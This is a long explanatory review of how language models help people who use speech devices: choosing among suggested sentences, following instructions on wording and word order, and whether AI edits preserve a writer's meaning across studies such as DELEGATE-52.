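A list of candidates is right if it includes the intended message. In the example, a list of all four messages always does, and the patient's choice supplies the missing two bits. The main drawback is reading time. The man who tested SpeakFaster in the lab needed about 13 seconds to choose a sentence when copying a script and about 21 seconds when composing his own, though the times varied a lot. By comparison, a single keypress took him between 3.5 and 5 seconds. Longer lists take longer to read, and in the simulations the benefit levelled off at around five options.

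A list is also less useful if it offers the same message twice. In another of KWickChat's examples, two of the four options were "i am good. what are you up to?" and differed only by the full stop. For the patient, one sentence for each of the four meanings, plus a "none of these" option, is more useful than five ways of refusing the sedative.

Clarifying questions narrow the choice in steps. "Are you the one who might take the sedative?" separates the first and third messages from the other two, and a second question identifies the right one of the remaining pair. Each yes-or-no answer supplies at most one bit, so the average number of questions is at least H(M | X). Two answers would take the man in the lab seven to ten seconds plus the time to read the questions, compared with about two and a half minutes to type the full sentence on his usual keyboard.

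People may still find the extra steps annoying. *Why So Serious?* (Weinberg, Kadoma and colleagues, 2025) tested four interfaces that help AAC users make jokes during a conversation. One, Wizard, had users choose keywords and then associations for them, much like answering a series of clarifying questions. The five participants rated it second best for matching what they wanted to say and worst for timing, and one complained of "too many steps". Another interface, Full-auto, suggested a joke without asking for anything, and several participants liked its simplicity. A quick guess may be worth the risk for a joke, which is no longer funny if it arrives late, but ten more seconds hardly matter with a sedative.

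With confirmation, the device says nothing until the speaker approves the text. Cai and colleagues recommend it, along with offering multiple options, to guard against errors that misrepresent the speaker. The speaker has to read one more sentence and make one more selection. In SpeakFaster, choosing a sentence also confirms it, because each sentence on the list has its own button that speaks it aloud. Someone who cannot read would need to hear the sentence privately first, which takes longer.

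### How much does a "yes" prove?

Approval is weak evidence if people also approve sentences they did not mean. Let p be the probability that the proposed sentence is right, r the probability that the speaker accepts a right one, and a the probability that the speaker accepts a wrong one. Then:

P(right | accepted) = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × a)

For the patient's three keywords, p is 0.25. If the patient accepts every right sentence and one wrong sentence in twenty, an accepted sentence is right 87 per cent of the time. If the patient instead accepts one wrong sentence in five, this falls to about 63 per cent. If the patient accepts every sentence, acceptance is no evidence that a sentence is right, and the figure stays at 25 per cent.

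There are reasons to expect *a* to be fairly high. In *It's Complicated*, Frisch, Wade and colleagues (2026) point out that users may settle for a "close-enough" prediction to save effort, and suggest that they may accept longer predictions more readily as they tire. This is a hypothesis, not an experimental result, but it is plausible for people who find every keystroke tiring. What counts as close enough also varies. Cai and colleagues list near misses such as "yes" for "yeah", which few people would bother to correct. Substituting "if" for "unless" looks like an equally small change on the screen, but it reverses the condition.

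In the SpeakFaster study, the 19 participants without disabilities copied scripted dialogues, and the sentences they approved had word error rates of 2.5 to 2.9 per cent, not significantly different from those with an ordinary keyboard. People who know exactly what they want to say therefore seem to reject most wrong suggestions. But the script stayed on the screen, so participants could compare each suggestion with it. In a real conversation, the speaker has to remember the intended message while reading five alternatives to it.

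Suggestions may also change what the speaker wants to say. In the study by Weinberg and colleagues, a researcher asked one participant whether she liked pineapple on pizza, and she let Full-auto answer. She accepted its first suggestion without editing it, which compared the taste to a "funky dance party" and called it "strangely delicious". She said of Full-auto's suggestions, "It matched my intentions and also influenced it." Another participant asked the same interface for new suggestions at least 24 times, used three of them after making changes, and otherwise typed their own jokes.

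With five participants and no comparison group, the study can't show how often or how strongly suggestions influence people. Nobody knows what the first participant would have said about pineapple without them. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to answer with or without suggestions, or with suggestions that lean in opposite directions, and compare their answers. The headphone test of facilitated communication followed the same logic.

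Such effects are hard to measure because there is usually no independent record of what a person meant. Frisch and colleagues describe the available options. Researchers can give participants a message to convey, which makes errors easy to count but prevents suggestions from shaping the message. They can check whether the conversation achieved its purpose, for example whether the listener carried out a request. Or they can have users review their own logs and rate each sentence's accuracy, but by then users may remember the suggestion better than the original thought.

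A confirmation shows that the speaker saw the text and allowed it to go out. If the speaker could understand the text, had enough time and could easily reject it, the confirmation is good evidence that they were willing to stand by the message. It does not show that they would have said the same thing without the suggestion, or that the listener will understand the sentence as they do, since finished sentences can be ambiguous too.

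Whether the device's influence matters depends on the message. Someone who reads a suggested joke, likes it and sends it means it by the time the device speaks. With the sedative, the nurse needs to know what the patient wanted before the device proposed anything, because treatment should not depend on which sentence the device listed first.

For messages like that, a device could show "unless my sister agrees", "if my sister agrees" and "whatever my sister says" in random order and ask the patient to choose. A patient who approves everything would always pass a yes-or-no check, but would pick the intended version only a third of the time. The extra screen takes perhaps another ten or twenty seconds, so it makes sense to reserve it for sentences that someone will act on.

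## How well do language models obey instructions about words and their order?

A speaker can also give instructions about wording. Suppose the patient enters "nurse", "call" and "sister", meaning that the nurse should call the sister, and the device instructs the model to use all three words in that order. This rules out "My sister should call the nurse", which reverses the roles, but it allows "The nurse got a call from my sister", in which the sister still makes the call. Instructions about words and their order can therefore prevent some wrong meanings, but they don't guarantee the intended one.

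Instructions also work only if the model obeys them. An instruction is part of the prompt, the text a model receives before it starts writing. Unlike constrained decoding, it cannot rule out any token.

### Single instructions

In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude 4.7 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a typical task, the model had to write a short essay on a topic such as renewable energy while following between one and twelve instructions about the essay's form. A program checked the answers, so every instruction had to allow an exact test, such as whether the word "solar" appears. The table gives the average success rate across models for seven of the 36 types of instruction.

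| Instruction | Given alone | All tasks (1 to 12 instructions) |
|---|---|---|
| Include certain words | 98% | 80% |
| Avoid a certain word | 98% | 90% |
| Write an exact number of sentences | 100% | 54% |
| Start the sentences in alphabetical order | 91% | 44% |
| Make every sentence longer (or shorter) than the last | 52% | 29% |
| Make the total word count divisible by a given number | 24% | 22% |
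| State the text's own word count correctly | 22% | 13% |

When the models had nothing else to do, they nearly always included required words and avoided forbidden ones. They could also count sentences, but not words. Their 24 per cent success rate at making the word count divisible by four could be mostly luck, because a text of random length would meet that requirement a quarter of the time.

Many of the failures on length were near misses. Vasileva also gave partial scores, so a 48-word answer gets about 0.96 when the target is 50, even though it fails the exact test. An error of two words would bother few speakers in a letter, but it matters when the last two words of a message do not fit on the screen.

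Some of the scores understate what the models can do. Vasileva asked the models to put their answers between two markers, but three of them often left the markers out, so the scoring program sometimes checked their reasoning along with the answer. A low token limit can also reduce scores. Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second when its limit was raised from 4,096 tokens to 16,384.

Success rates look much higher for instructions that no program can check. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) tested seven somewhat older models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and reported that each obeyed the instruction to use unambiguous language at least 99 per cent of the time. But another language model, GPT-4o mini, judged the responses, and a sentence can be unambiguous without saying what the speaker meant.

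### Forbidden words that the answer needs

A language model can easily avoid a word that the text doesn't need. If a patient wants to explain a hospital appointment without the word "cancer", the instruction is harder to follow because the subject repeatedly makes that word likely.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines this problem in one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. When asked to name the capital of France without using the word "Paris", the model often answers "Paris". It fails when the ban doesn't lower the word's probability enough to offset the question, which raises it. Because the ban has to name the word, it sometimes makes the word more likely. Telling the model what to say instead may work better than telling it what to avoid.

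The game of Taboo tests the same skill, since players have to describe a target word without using five closely related ones. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, gave 194 Italian Taboo cards to two open models. When the prompt did not mention the forbidden words, at most 34 per cent of the descriptions happened to follow the rules, so these words were hard to avoid. When the prompt listed them, Gemma 3 4B followed the rules 91 per cent of the time. gpt-oss-20b followed them 97 per cent of the time if it reasoned in writing before answering and 72 per cent if it did not.

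With reasoning, gpt-oss-20b never used the exact forbidden words. Its remaining errors were all words with the same root as a forbidden word, which the prompt had also banned. A program that searched only for the exact words would have missed all of these errors. Similarly, a search for "cancer" can miss "oncology", and a search for only the whole word can also miss "cancerous".

A compliance rate of 91 per cent does not show that a listener would understand the descriptions. Candussio and colleagues had the two models guess the target words from them. For the descriptions Gemma wrote under the ban, the right word was among Gemma's ten most likely guesses 11 per cent of the time and among gpt-oss-20b's 4 per cent of the time. The researchers compared only the first token of the word. Both models also guessed poorly from descriptions written without the ban, so the ban is probably not the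 cause.

Sometimes the ban itself seems to do harm. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) reports that when models were given small restrictions on wording, such as a ban on commas, the quality of their answers collapsed even when they complied. They complied more than 90 per cent of the time for most of the restrictions. The judges rated answers partly on how comprehensive they were. A less comprehensive text may omit part of the speaker's message, so a device that bans a word should check for omissions as well as for the word.

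### Several instructions at once

A speech device could tell a model to include "sedative", "sister" and "unless", keep the words in order and stay under fifteen words. If the model obeyed each of these five instructions 90 per cent of the time and its failures were independent, it would obey all five only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵).

Vasileva found that success on each instruction also falls as the number of instructions k grows. Averaged over all models, the success rate per instruction was close to

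72% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹

When given eight instructions, models obeyed each one about 41 per cent of the time and all eight in 5.7 per cent of tasks. GPT-5.5 did best, but even it obeyed every instruction in fewer than half of tasks once there were seven. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half with three or fewer instructions.

Vasileva's description of the failures as nearly independent can't fully explain the results, because 0.41 to the eighth power is less than 0.1 per cent. Part of the gap comes from averaging over very different models, since GPT-5.5 still obeyed 80 per cent of individual instructions at that point. Failures also cluster somewhat. For example, an answer with the wrong number of sentences breaks every rule that depends on that number.

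A program that can detect a failure can also ask the model to try again. Vasileva gave three models five attempts at each task and counted a success if any attempt satisfied every instruction. This let the models follow one or two more instructions, but the improvement was only about two fifths of what independent attempts would have produced. The five answers nearly always had different wording but still tended to fail on the same tasks. A device that repeats the request until the text passes may therefore keep the patient waiting a long time, and it needs a fallback for when the attempts run out, such as asking the patient.

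Some instructions contradict each other, as when Vasileva asked for the word "telephone" and banned the letter "e". In conflicts of this type, models included the required word 73 per cent of the time and never obeyed the ban. Some models, such as GPT-5.2, often replied that a task was impossible, while others, such as the Llama models, almost never did.

### Keeping words in order

The most detailed test of word order uses older models, mostly from 2024. *Revisiting Compositional Generalization Capability of Large Language Models Considering Instruction Following Ability* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2025) adapts an existing test, CommonGen, which gives a model a few everyday words, such as "dog", "catch", "throw" and "frisbee", and asks for a sentence containing all of them. The new version, Ordered CommonGen, puts each of 192 four-word sets into all 24 possible orders and asks for a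 sentence that uses the words "in the specified order". Six wordings of the request bring the total to 27,648 prompts for each of 36 models. Inflected forms such as "caught" count as the original word.

| Model | Share of the words included | Sentences with all four words in the requested order |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 98.9% | 74.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.3% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 96.7% | 53.3% |
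| GPT-3.5 | 92.7% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.2% | 32.7% |

Llama 3.1 405B scored best of the 36 models, but it got the order wrong or left out a word about a quarter of the time. The better models did use the listed order more often when told to. Without the phrase "in the specified order", Llama 3.1 405B produced the listed order 19 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 23 per cent. A model that always wrote the same sentence, whatever the order of the list, would match one list in 24, or about 4 per cent, so these models evidently follow the listed order to some degree even when nobody asks them to.

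Language models sometimes write a familiar sentence instead of following the instructed word order. Gemma 2 2B, given "dock", "dog", "jump" and "water", wrote "The dog jumped off the dock into the water" for all 24 orders of the list. About 14 per cent of GPT-4o's sentences and 24 per cent of Gemini 1.5 Flash's were repeats of this kind. Models also did worse when the nouns and verbs came in an awkward sequence. Averaged over all the models, 47 per cent of sentences were right when the list ran verb, noun, verb, noun, but only 27 per cent when it had two nouns followed by two verbs.

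All 4,608 ordered lists could be satisfied, since at least one model succeeded on each with at least one of the prompts. One formula works for any list, and Sakai and colleagues showed it to the models. Their example prompt contained "apple", "place", "tree" and "pick", with the answer "My favorite words are apple, place, tree, and pick." Llama 3.1 405B rose to 88 per cent, but GPT-4o gained less than three points and most models got worse. Instead of copying the formula, they often went back to writing natural sentences, with the words in the order they tended to produce.

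That formula would be useless to a patient, because "My favourite words are nurse, call and sister" passes the test but doesn't ask anyone to do anything. A model that favours natural sentences at least tends to produce something a person might say, which is often what the speaker wants, but it will also turn an unusual message into a common one.

The exact wording of the request also affected the scores. The average was 40 per cent when the prompt listed the words first, followed by "Write a sentence that includes all these words in the specified order". It was 29 per cent when the prompt began "Generate a sentence that includes all the following words in the specified order" and ended with the list.

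Newer models would probably do better on Ordered CommonGen. Llama 3.1 405B, which did best on it, completed only 12 per cent of Vasileva's tasks in full, compared with 64 per cent for GPT-5.5. Vasileva's ordering tasks are not a direct replacement, because a writer who needs sentences in alphabetical order can choose almost any first words, while Ordered CommonGen fixes all four words and allows only one sentence.

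### Why do models miss such simple instructions?

Part of the explanation is that a model writes one token at a time and does not go back. Suppose it has to use "sister", "sedative" and "not" in that order. The natural opening, "Do not give me", puts "not" first. "Unless my sister agrees, the sedative is not for me" would work, but the model has to start with a structure that allows this order. Models can go wrong early in a text. In Vasileva's tests with banned letters, the first banned letter appeared in the opening fifth of the text in 71 per cent of failed attempts.

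If early commitment is the problem, working out the sentence before writing it should help. The results for gpt-oss-20b in Taboo support this, as does a smaller experiment by Sakai and colleagues. Using one of their six prompts, they compared GPT-4o mini with o1-mini, a model that reasons at length before it answers. GPT-4o mini got 43 per cent of the sentences right and o1-mini got 85 per cent. The two models may differ in other ways, so reasoning may not explain the whole gain.

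On the other hand, Vasileva found no benefit from telling GPT-5.5, Claude 4.7 Opus and DeepSeek V4 Pro to plan before writing. A larger token allowance did help DeepSeek, whether or not it was asked to plan. A likely reason is that such models already reason before answering, so they need enough tokens to reason with more than they need a reminder to plan.

Another proposed cause is that models process tokens rather than words. Before a model receives any text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens and replaces each one with a number. The number contains no information about the token's spelling, so the model has to learn spelling and word length indirectly from its training. This would explain why Vasileva's models avoided a forbidden word 98 per cent of the time but a forbidden letter only 47 per cent of the time, when each ban was given alone.

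However, a ban on a letter is harder for people too, because it excludes a large part of the vocabulary. Comparing a letter ban with a ban on an equally common set of whole words would help separate the two explanations. If models did much better with the word ban, tokens would be the more likely cause.

The third cause is training. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. This is one way models learn to follow instructions, but it can also make them use certain words unusually often. The best-known example is "delve", which readers noticed appearing often in chatbot text.

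A standard formula for this kind of training shows how a slight preference can turn into heavy overuse. In the ideal case, training changes the probability of each text y to

new P(y) ∝ old P(y) × e^(r(y) / β)

where r(y) is the reward that the text earns and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its old behaviour. Take two versions of a text that differ only in whether they say "delve" or "look". If people choose the "delve" version 55 per cent of the time, the usual statistical model of such choices gives it a reward advantage of ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of "delve" by e², which is about 7.4. A version that the model used to write once in a thousand times now appears about seven times in a thousand, although people hardly preferred it.

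Real training only approximates this formula, and the calculation does not show how much of the overuse it explains. Some words may be common in chatbots' output because they were common in the text the models first learned from. To separate the two causes, researchers need to count words in the same model's output before and after preference training, because comparing a chatbot with human writers mixes them together.

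An overused word is harmless if it means the same as the word it replaces. The substitution matters more when the speaker chose the original word for a reason, as writers do in essays they give a model to edit.

### Which outputs can a model produce at all?

A low success rate might be due to a bad prompt. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) therefore ask which outputs a model can produce across a given range of prompts. They borrow their definitions from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to control systems such as aircraft and power stations.

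Take a conversation that starts with some text x₀, such as "Hello". The user asks for a string of five characters, the model answers, and the user can reply with a correction such as "No, that was 8 characters. Try again." A program measures some property y of each answer, here its length. The **reachable set** contains every value of y that some sequence of inputs can produce after t turns from that starting text:

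R(x₀, U, t) = {y : some inputs u₀, …, uₜ₋₁ from U give yₜ = y}

U is the range of inputs the user may choose from. The **controllable set** contains the values the user can reach from every starting text. Suppose the only starting texts are "Hi" and "Hello". If the user can get lengths 2, 3 and 5 after "Hi" and 3, 5 and 8 after "Hello", the controllable set is {3, 5}.

Nobody can try every input, so Cheng and colleagues estimate the sets by sampling. They divide the possible measurements into N bins and ignore any bin that turns up with a probability below p. A bin with probability p or more escapes m random samples with a probability of at most (1 − p)ᵐ. The chance of missing any of the N bins is therefore at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. Keeping that below a chosen error δ_R requires

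m ≥ max(N, log(δ_R / N) / log(1 − p))

This covers one starting text. For the controllable set, they draw k starting texts at random, estimate the reachable set of each and keep only the bins that appear in all of them. They also relax the definition, so that a bin counts as controllable if it is reachable from at least a share 1 − α of starting texts. A bin that falls short of this standard survives all k comparisons with a probability below (1 − α)ᵏ, provided that the estimates for the individual texts are right. The second bound follows:

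k ≥ log(ε × δ_C) / log(1 − α)

Here ε limits how much of the estimated set is there by mistake, and δ_C is the probability of exceeding that limit. Confidence in the whole result is at least (1 − δ_C)(1 − δ_R)ᵏ.

Suppose a developer wants to know which lengths from one to ten characters a model can produce, so N = 10. With p = 0.05 and δ_R = 0.001, the first bound gives 179.6, so the developer needs 180 samples for each starting text. With α = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and δ_C = 0.05, the second gives 50.3, which rounds up to 51 starting texts. The developer therefore has to run 51 × 180 = 9,180 conversations for a confidence of 0.95 × 0.999⁵¹, or about 90 per cent.

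The bounds can be used on commercial systems because they don't require knowledge of how the model works. They are also conservative. In a check on one model, the first bound required 104 samples when about 40 would have been enough. The second step is stricter than it looks because a single failure removes a bin. A length that is reachable from 95 per cent of starting texts meets the developer's standard but has only about a 7 per cent chance of surviving all 51 comparisons (0.95⁵¹). The method may therefore report that a length is not controllable when the model fails from only a few starting texts.

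Cheng and colleagues applied the method to three small models, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. In one task, the user asked for a story with a given level of formality, from 0 to 100 per cent, and another program scored the result. With no examples in the prompt, no model could cover the whole range within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3 and Gemma3 could, to within ten percentage points, but SmolLM3 still could not.

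Corrections did not always bring the model closer to the target. In one conversation, the user asked Qwen for 96.31 per cent formality and got 99.72. The user kept saying that the text was too formal, and Qwen offered "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once", then changed "at once" to "immediately", then to "without delay", and finally back to "at once", but the score never fell below 99.6.

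Results on length varied just as much. When given examples, Gemma's controllable set covered 80 per cent of the string lengths from one to ten characters, the most of the three models. When the user asked for a sentence with a given average word length, Gemma covered 61 per cent of the range, SmolLM3 18 per cent and Qwen 7 per cent. Qwen tended to repeat stock sentences such as the one about the quick brown fox, much as the models in Ordered CommonGen repeated the dog and the dock. But Qwen was the only one with full control over whether a number was even or odd.

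In a series of Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), larger models had better control over formality, string length and word length. For formality, the range the user could reach kept growing with size, but accuracy levelled off. Given no examples, the 14-billion-parameter model still missed the requested level by about 25 points on average, compared with 33 for choosing levels at random. No language model in these experiments was larger, so the results are only weak evidence of how the far larger systems that many people use would perform.

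A speaker also needs more than reachability, because a value is reachable if some input produces it, even a request for something else. In an extreme case, Cheng and colleagues found two image generators that could produce the full range of colour saturation, but the saturation of their pictures had almost nothing to do with what the user had asked for.

The guarantee holds only for the inputs, starting texts and measurement that the developer chose. A result based on polite opening lines would not carry over to a patient's half-finished keywords. In principle, a developer could measure a text's message instead of its length, using the four readings of "sedative", "sister" and "not" as the bins. The measuring program would then have to distinguish "if my sister agrees" from "unless my sister agrees", which is much harder than counting characters.

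## Do models keep a writer's meaning when they edit?

Someone who asks a model to edit a draft has already written out the message, so the model doesn't have to infer it from keywords. It could also satisfy many requests by copying most of the text. Editing should therefore be one of the easier tasks in which to stay faithful to the input.

What counts as an error depends on the request. *Making Revisions Understandable* (2026), a survey of research on revision, describes a common division between surface edits, such as correcting spelling, and edits that change meaning, such as adding information. A writer who asks only for grammar corrections has agreed to surface edits but not to changes of meaning. When a writer asks a model to "make this more persuasive", it is much less clear which changes they have agreed to.

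### Essays about money and happiness

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) first asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and 55 to write with a GPT-4o mini chat window, which they could use however they liked.

According to their own reports and the chat logs, 28 of the 55 writers generated less than 40 per cent of their text with the model, including 12 who generated none. The other 27 were the heavy users. A second model, GPT-4o, then classified each essay as for, against or neutral.

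The share of neutral essays was 68.9 per cent higher, in relative terms, among heavy users than in the control group. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were as satisfied with them as people who wrote alone. Light users' ratings resembled those of the control group.

The study randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how heavily to use it. People without a firm opinion may be more willing to let a model write for them, and they might have written neutral essays anyway. Abdulhai and colleagues cite research in which students who struggled with writing were more likely to adopt AI text wholesale. Comparing all 55 people who had access to the model with all 45 who did not would avoid this problem, although the light users would dilute any effect.

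The questionnaire before the essay covered AI and writing habits but not money and happiness, so there is no record of the writers' earlier opinions to compare with their essays. We therefore can't tell whether the neutral essays misrepresent their writers. The ratings of voice are more direct evidence, since only the writer can judge whether an essay sounds like them, but an essay can keep someone's argument even if it doesn't sound like them.

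The study's analysis of professional writing has the same problem. Abdulhai and colleagues took about 9,000 papers from a 2026 machine learning conference, each with one review by a person and one that detection software classed as AI-generated. Scores averaged 4.43 out of 10 in the generated reviews and 4.13 in the human ones. The paper's abstract reports a gap of a full point, which these averages don't support. The generated reviews also contained more comments on reproducibility and fewer on clarity. The quality of the papers can't explain the gap, because each pair of reviews covers the same paper, but reviewers who have AI write their reviews may differ from those who don't.

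### Eighty-six drafts and five requests

To study editing alone, Abdulhai and colleagues used essays that 86 university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had argued for or against self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised the essay. The researchers gave the first drafts and the comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, so they could compare each model's revision with the student's own.

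The models received five requests: revise the essay, rewrite it at a similar length, revise it for grammar, finish it from the first paragraph, or expand on its ideas. They changed far more than the students had. On a measure of how much word frequencies differ before and after editing, where 0 means no difference, the students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. With the general request to revise the essay, Claude Haiku averaged 0.476, and many of GPT-5 mini's revisions scored above 0.7. The three models also cut pronouns by 40 to 60 per cent, which made the essays less personal.

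Abdulhai and colleagues then measured changes in meaning with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar lists. The students' revisions moved their essays short distances in various directions, while the models' edits moved them further and mostly in one direction.

Part of this difference comes from the instructions. The paper describes one request as asking for "minimal edits", but the prompt in its appendix was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count." A model that rewrote the essay was following the prompt, so the large shifts are not evidence that it made changes nobody requested.

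The grammar request is a better test, but the results depended on whether the model also saw the expert's comments. On one embedding scale, grammar edits made without the comments moved the essays 0.012 for Gemini and 0.013 for GPT-5 mini. Adding the comments roughly tripled the distances, to 0.033 and 0.042. Many of the comments concerned claims, evidence and reasoning, so some of the changes may have been attempts to follow that advice. A writer who pastes in a draft and asks only for grammar corrections is closer to the condition without comments.

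### How a grammar edit reversed a premise

Small shifts can still do damage. One student concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, asked to revise the essay for grammar, made these changes:

| The student's draft | After the grammar edit | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" | "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" | Reverses the premise |
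| "perhaps America is not ready" | "America is not ready" | Removes the doubt |
| No condition on the conclusion | "until we can implement them efficiently" | Makes the objection temporary |
| "lingering tension" | Tension that will last "until production costs are reduced" | Adds a claim about costs |

Write B for the weight of the benefits and D for the weight of the drawbacks. The student's premise is that B is not greater than D:

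B ≤ D

The edited premise is that D is not greater than B:

D ≤ B

Both can be true only if the two sides balance exactly. The conclusion still opposes the cars, but the premise now favours them, so the student appears to have reasoned backwards. The student's two sentences were already grammatical, and none of the four changes corrects an error.

A likely cause is that "the drawbacks outweigh the benefits" is a stock phrase. The model may have replaced two informal words with "drawbacks" and "benefits" in their usual order and left "do not" where it was. Models in the word-order tests also fell back on familiar sentences. The remark about production costs could have come from the expert's comments.

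It is unclear how often models change a writer's conclusion. Abdulhai and colleagues write that this happened frequently, but they base this on reading examples. Embedding distances can't be used to count these changes, because a formal paraphrase can move an essay a long way without altering a single claim, and swapping "benefits" and "drawbacks" can reverse a conclusion while leaving nearly all the words in place. The three editing models were also small, cheap versions even when the study appeared.

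Other evidence suggests that much of a message's content survives. *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (2026) measured what four models removed when they polished messages. For every 10 per cent of tokens changed, the messages lost 9.7 points of measured toxicity and 7.8 points on the politeness scale, but less than one point on topic or sentiment.

This is reassuring for someone whose message is friendly, but less so for an angry patient, whose tone is part of the message. A text can also stay on topic while its argument is reversed, as the student's was.

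### Twenty edits in a row

People who delegate work to a model may have it edit the same document many times. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tests this using DELEGATE-52, which covers 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography, music notation, recipes and fiction. Each test uses a real document from the web, 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long. The model also receives related files that it does not need.

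Every task consists of an edit and an instruction to undo it. For example, a model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, it merges the files back into one, in date order. A perfect model would recover the original accounts, so the researchers can measure damage without writing a correct answer for each edit.

A program for each domain breaks the original and the recovered document into parts and compares them. For recipes, it computes

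score = 0.4 × ingredients + 0.4 × steps + 0.2 × tips

where each term runs from 0 (nothing matches) to 1 (everything does). If the steps and tips come back intact but the ingredients score 0.75, the recipe scores 0.9, or 90 on the paper's scale of 0 to 100. Turning 200 grams of butter into 800 lowers the score. Writing it as 0.2 kilograms does not.

Laban and colleagues tested 19 models on chains of ten of these round trips, or 20 interactions. The table shows the three best models and, for comparison, the older GPT-4o. A large loss means a drop of at least ten points in one round trip.

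| Model | Score after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with at least one large loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

Most round trips by the stronger models left the document almost intact and a few did serious harm, although the averages suggest steady loss. Large losses accounted for about 80 per cent of the damage. Weaker models did damage mostly by deleting content, and the best ones mostly by altering it incorrectly. For someone checking the result, a wrong figure in an otherwise complete table is probably harder to spot than a missing page.

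Scores fell further on longer documents. After 20 interactions, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on those of about 10,000. Removing the unnecessary files raised its score in the main test from 71.5 to 77.8.

### Why code survives better than prose

Laban and colleagues call a model ready for delegated work in a domain if it still scores at least 98 after 20 interactions. In Python programming, 17 of the 19 models met this standard. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best overall, met it in only 11 of the 52 domains. Models generally did worse on natural-language documents, such as recipes and fiction, than on code.

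One explanation is that code is repetitive and tightly structured, whereas prose is less repetitive and uses a wider vocabulary. Training probably matters too, because developers can automatically reward a model when its program runs correctly, but they can't run an edited letter to check that it still makes the same complaint. The comparison is only approximate because each domain has its own scoring program, so a score of 80 for a recipe may not represent the same damage as 80 for a spreadsheet.

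Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models tools for reading files, writing files and running code, which let them search and replace text instead of writing out the whole document again. With the tools, scores fell by an average of six points, and GPT 5.4 went from 71.5 to 68.3. However, the models often didn't use the tools to make precise changes. GPT-4.1 relied on code alone for only 10 per cent of its edits and GPT 5.4 for 45 per cent. Most of the rest involved writing out files directly, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well targeted edits work when a system requires them.

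*Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, the researchers' May 2026 follow-up post for Microsoft Research, stresses the limits of this set-up. It says commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification steps and specialised tools, but gives no figures for the improvement. It also describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with little human checking between steps, which does not measure whether users got what they wanted.

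### What a round trip cannot show

A round-trip score doesn't show whether any single edit was right. Suppose a patient's care plan says "No sedative unless my sister agrees," and a model is asked first to put it into formal language and then to put it back into plain language. A model that makes neither edit gets a perfect score because the plan is unchanged. A model that changes "unless" to "if" in the formal version and restores "unless" in the plain one gets the same score, although a nurse who followed the formal version would do the opposite of what the patient wanted.

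Laban and colleagues argue that errors will rarely cancel out this exactly. They also used GPT 5.4 to check whether the models attempted the edits. It judged that the models carried out at least part of the instruction in 93.8 per cent of steps, and only part of it in 16.7 per cent. Partial edits are easier to undo, so the published scores may slightly overstate how well the models did.

A low score is also ambiguous, because the error may have occurred during the edit or while undoing it. GPT 5.4 lost an average of 5.7 points in its first round trip, but the two steps may not have contributed equally. If splitting accounts into files is easy and merging them is hard, a user who only wanted the split would see much less damage.

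The method also rules out the requests that Abdulhai and colleagues studied. "Improve the writing style" has many acceptable results and no unique edit that reverses it, so DELEGATE-52 tests only precise operations with one correct outcome.

### What the two studies establish together

Abdulhai and colleagues studied ordinary requests to edit ordinary prose, but they used small models and did not count changed claims. Laban and colleagues measured damage to content using some of the strongest models of early 2026, but they used artificial chains of edits in which half the steps undo earlier work. In both studies, models changed material that the instructions gave them no reason to change, so unrequested changes are probably not limited to weak models or vague requests. Neither study shows how often a current model alters a writer's claim in a single edit.

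Newer models would probably do better, because the GPT models' scores on DELEGATE-52 rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in 16 months, but nobody appears to have published a rerun on later models. The closest recent evidence is *WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which gave eight newer systems editing tasks in Microsoft Word, such as making a word bold or inserting a chart. A program checked both the requested change and relevant parts of the document that should have stayed the same.

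Claude Opus 5 passed 87.5 per cent of the single edits and 84.4 per cent of the combined ones. Three people who did the same tasks averaged 85.2 and 69.4 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 67.6 and 61.5 per cent. These tasks concern objects and formatting, so passing them does not show whether a system would preserve an argument in a rewrite, and a system may fail because it did too little. In a related test of document editing, *DocOps* (2026) also reports that performance falls substantially when tasks involve more steps and more structure to preserve.

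### Asking for fewer changes

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to change only what needs changing. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) tested this on code in *When Models Edit Too Much*. They planted bugs in the solutions to 400 programming problems, so they knew the smallest repair for each, and measured how far the models' edits exceeded it. Even strong models such as GPT-5.5 rewrote more than necessary.

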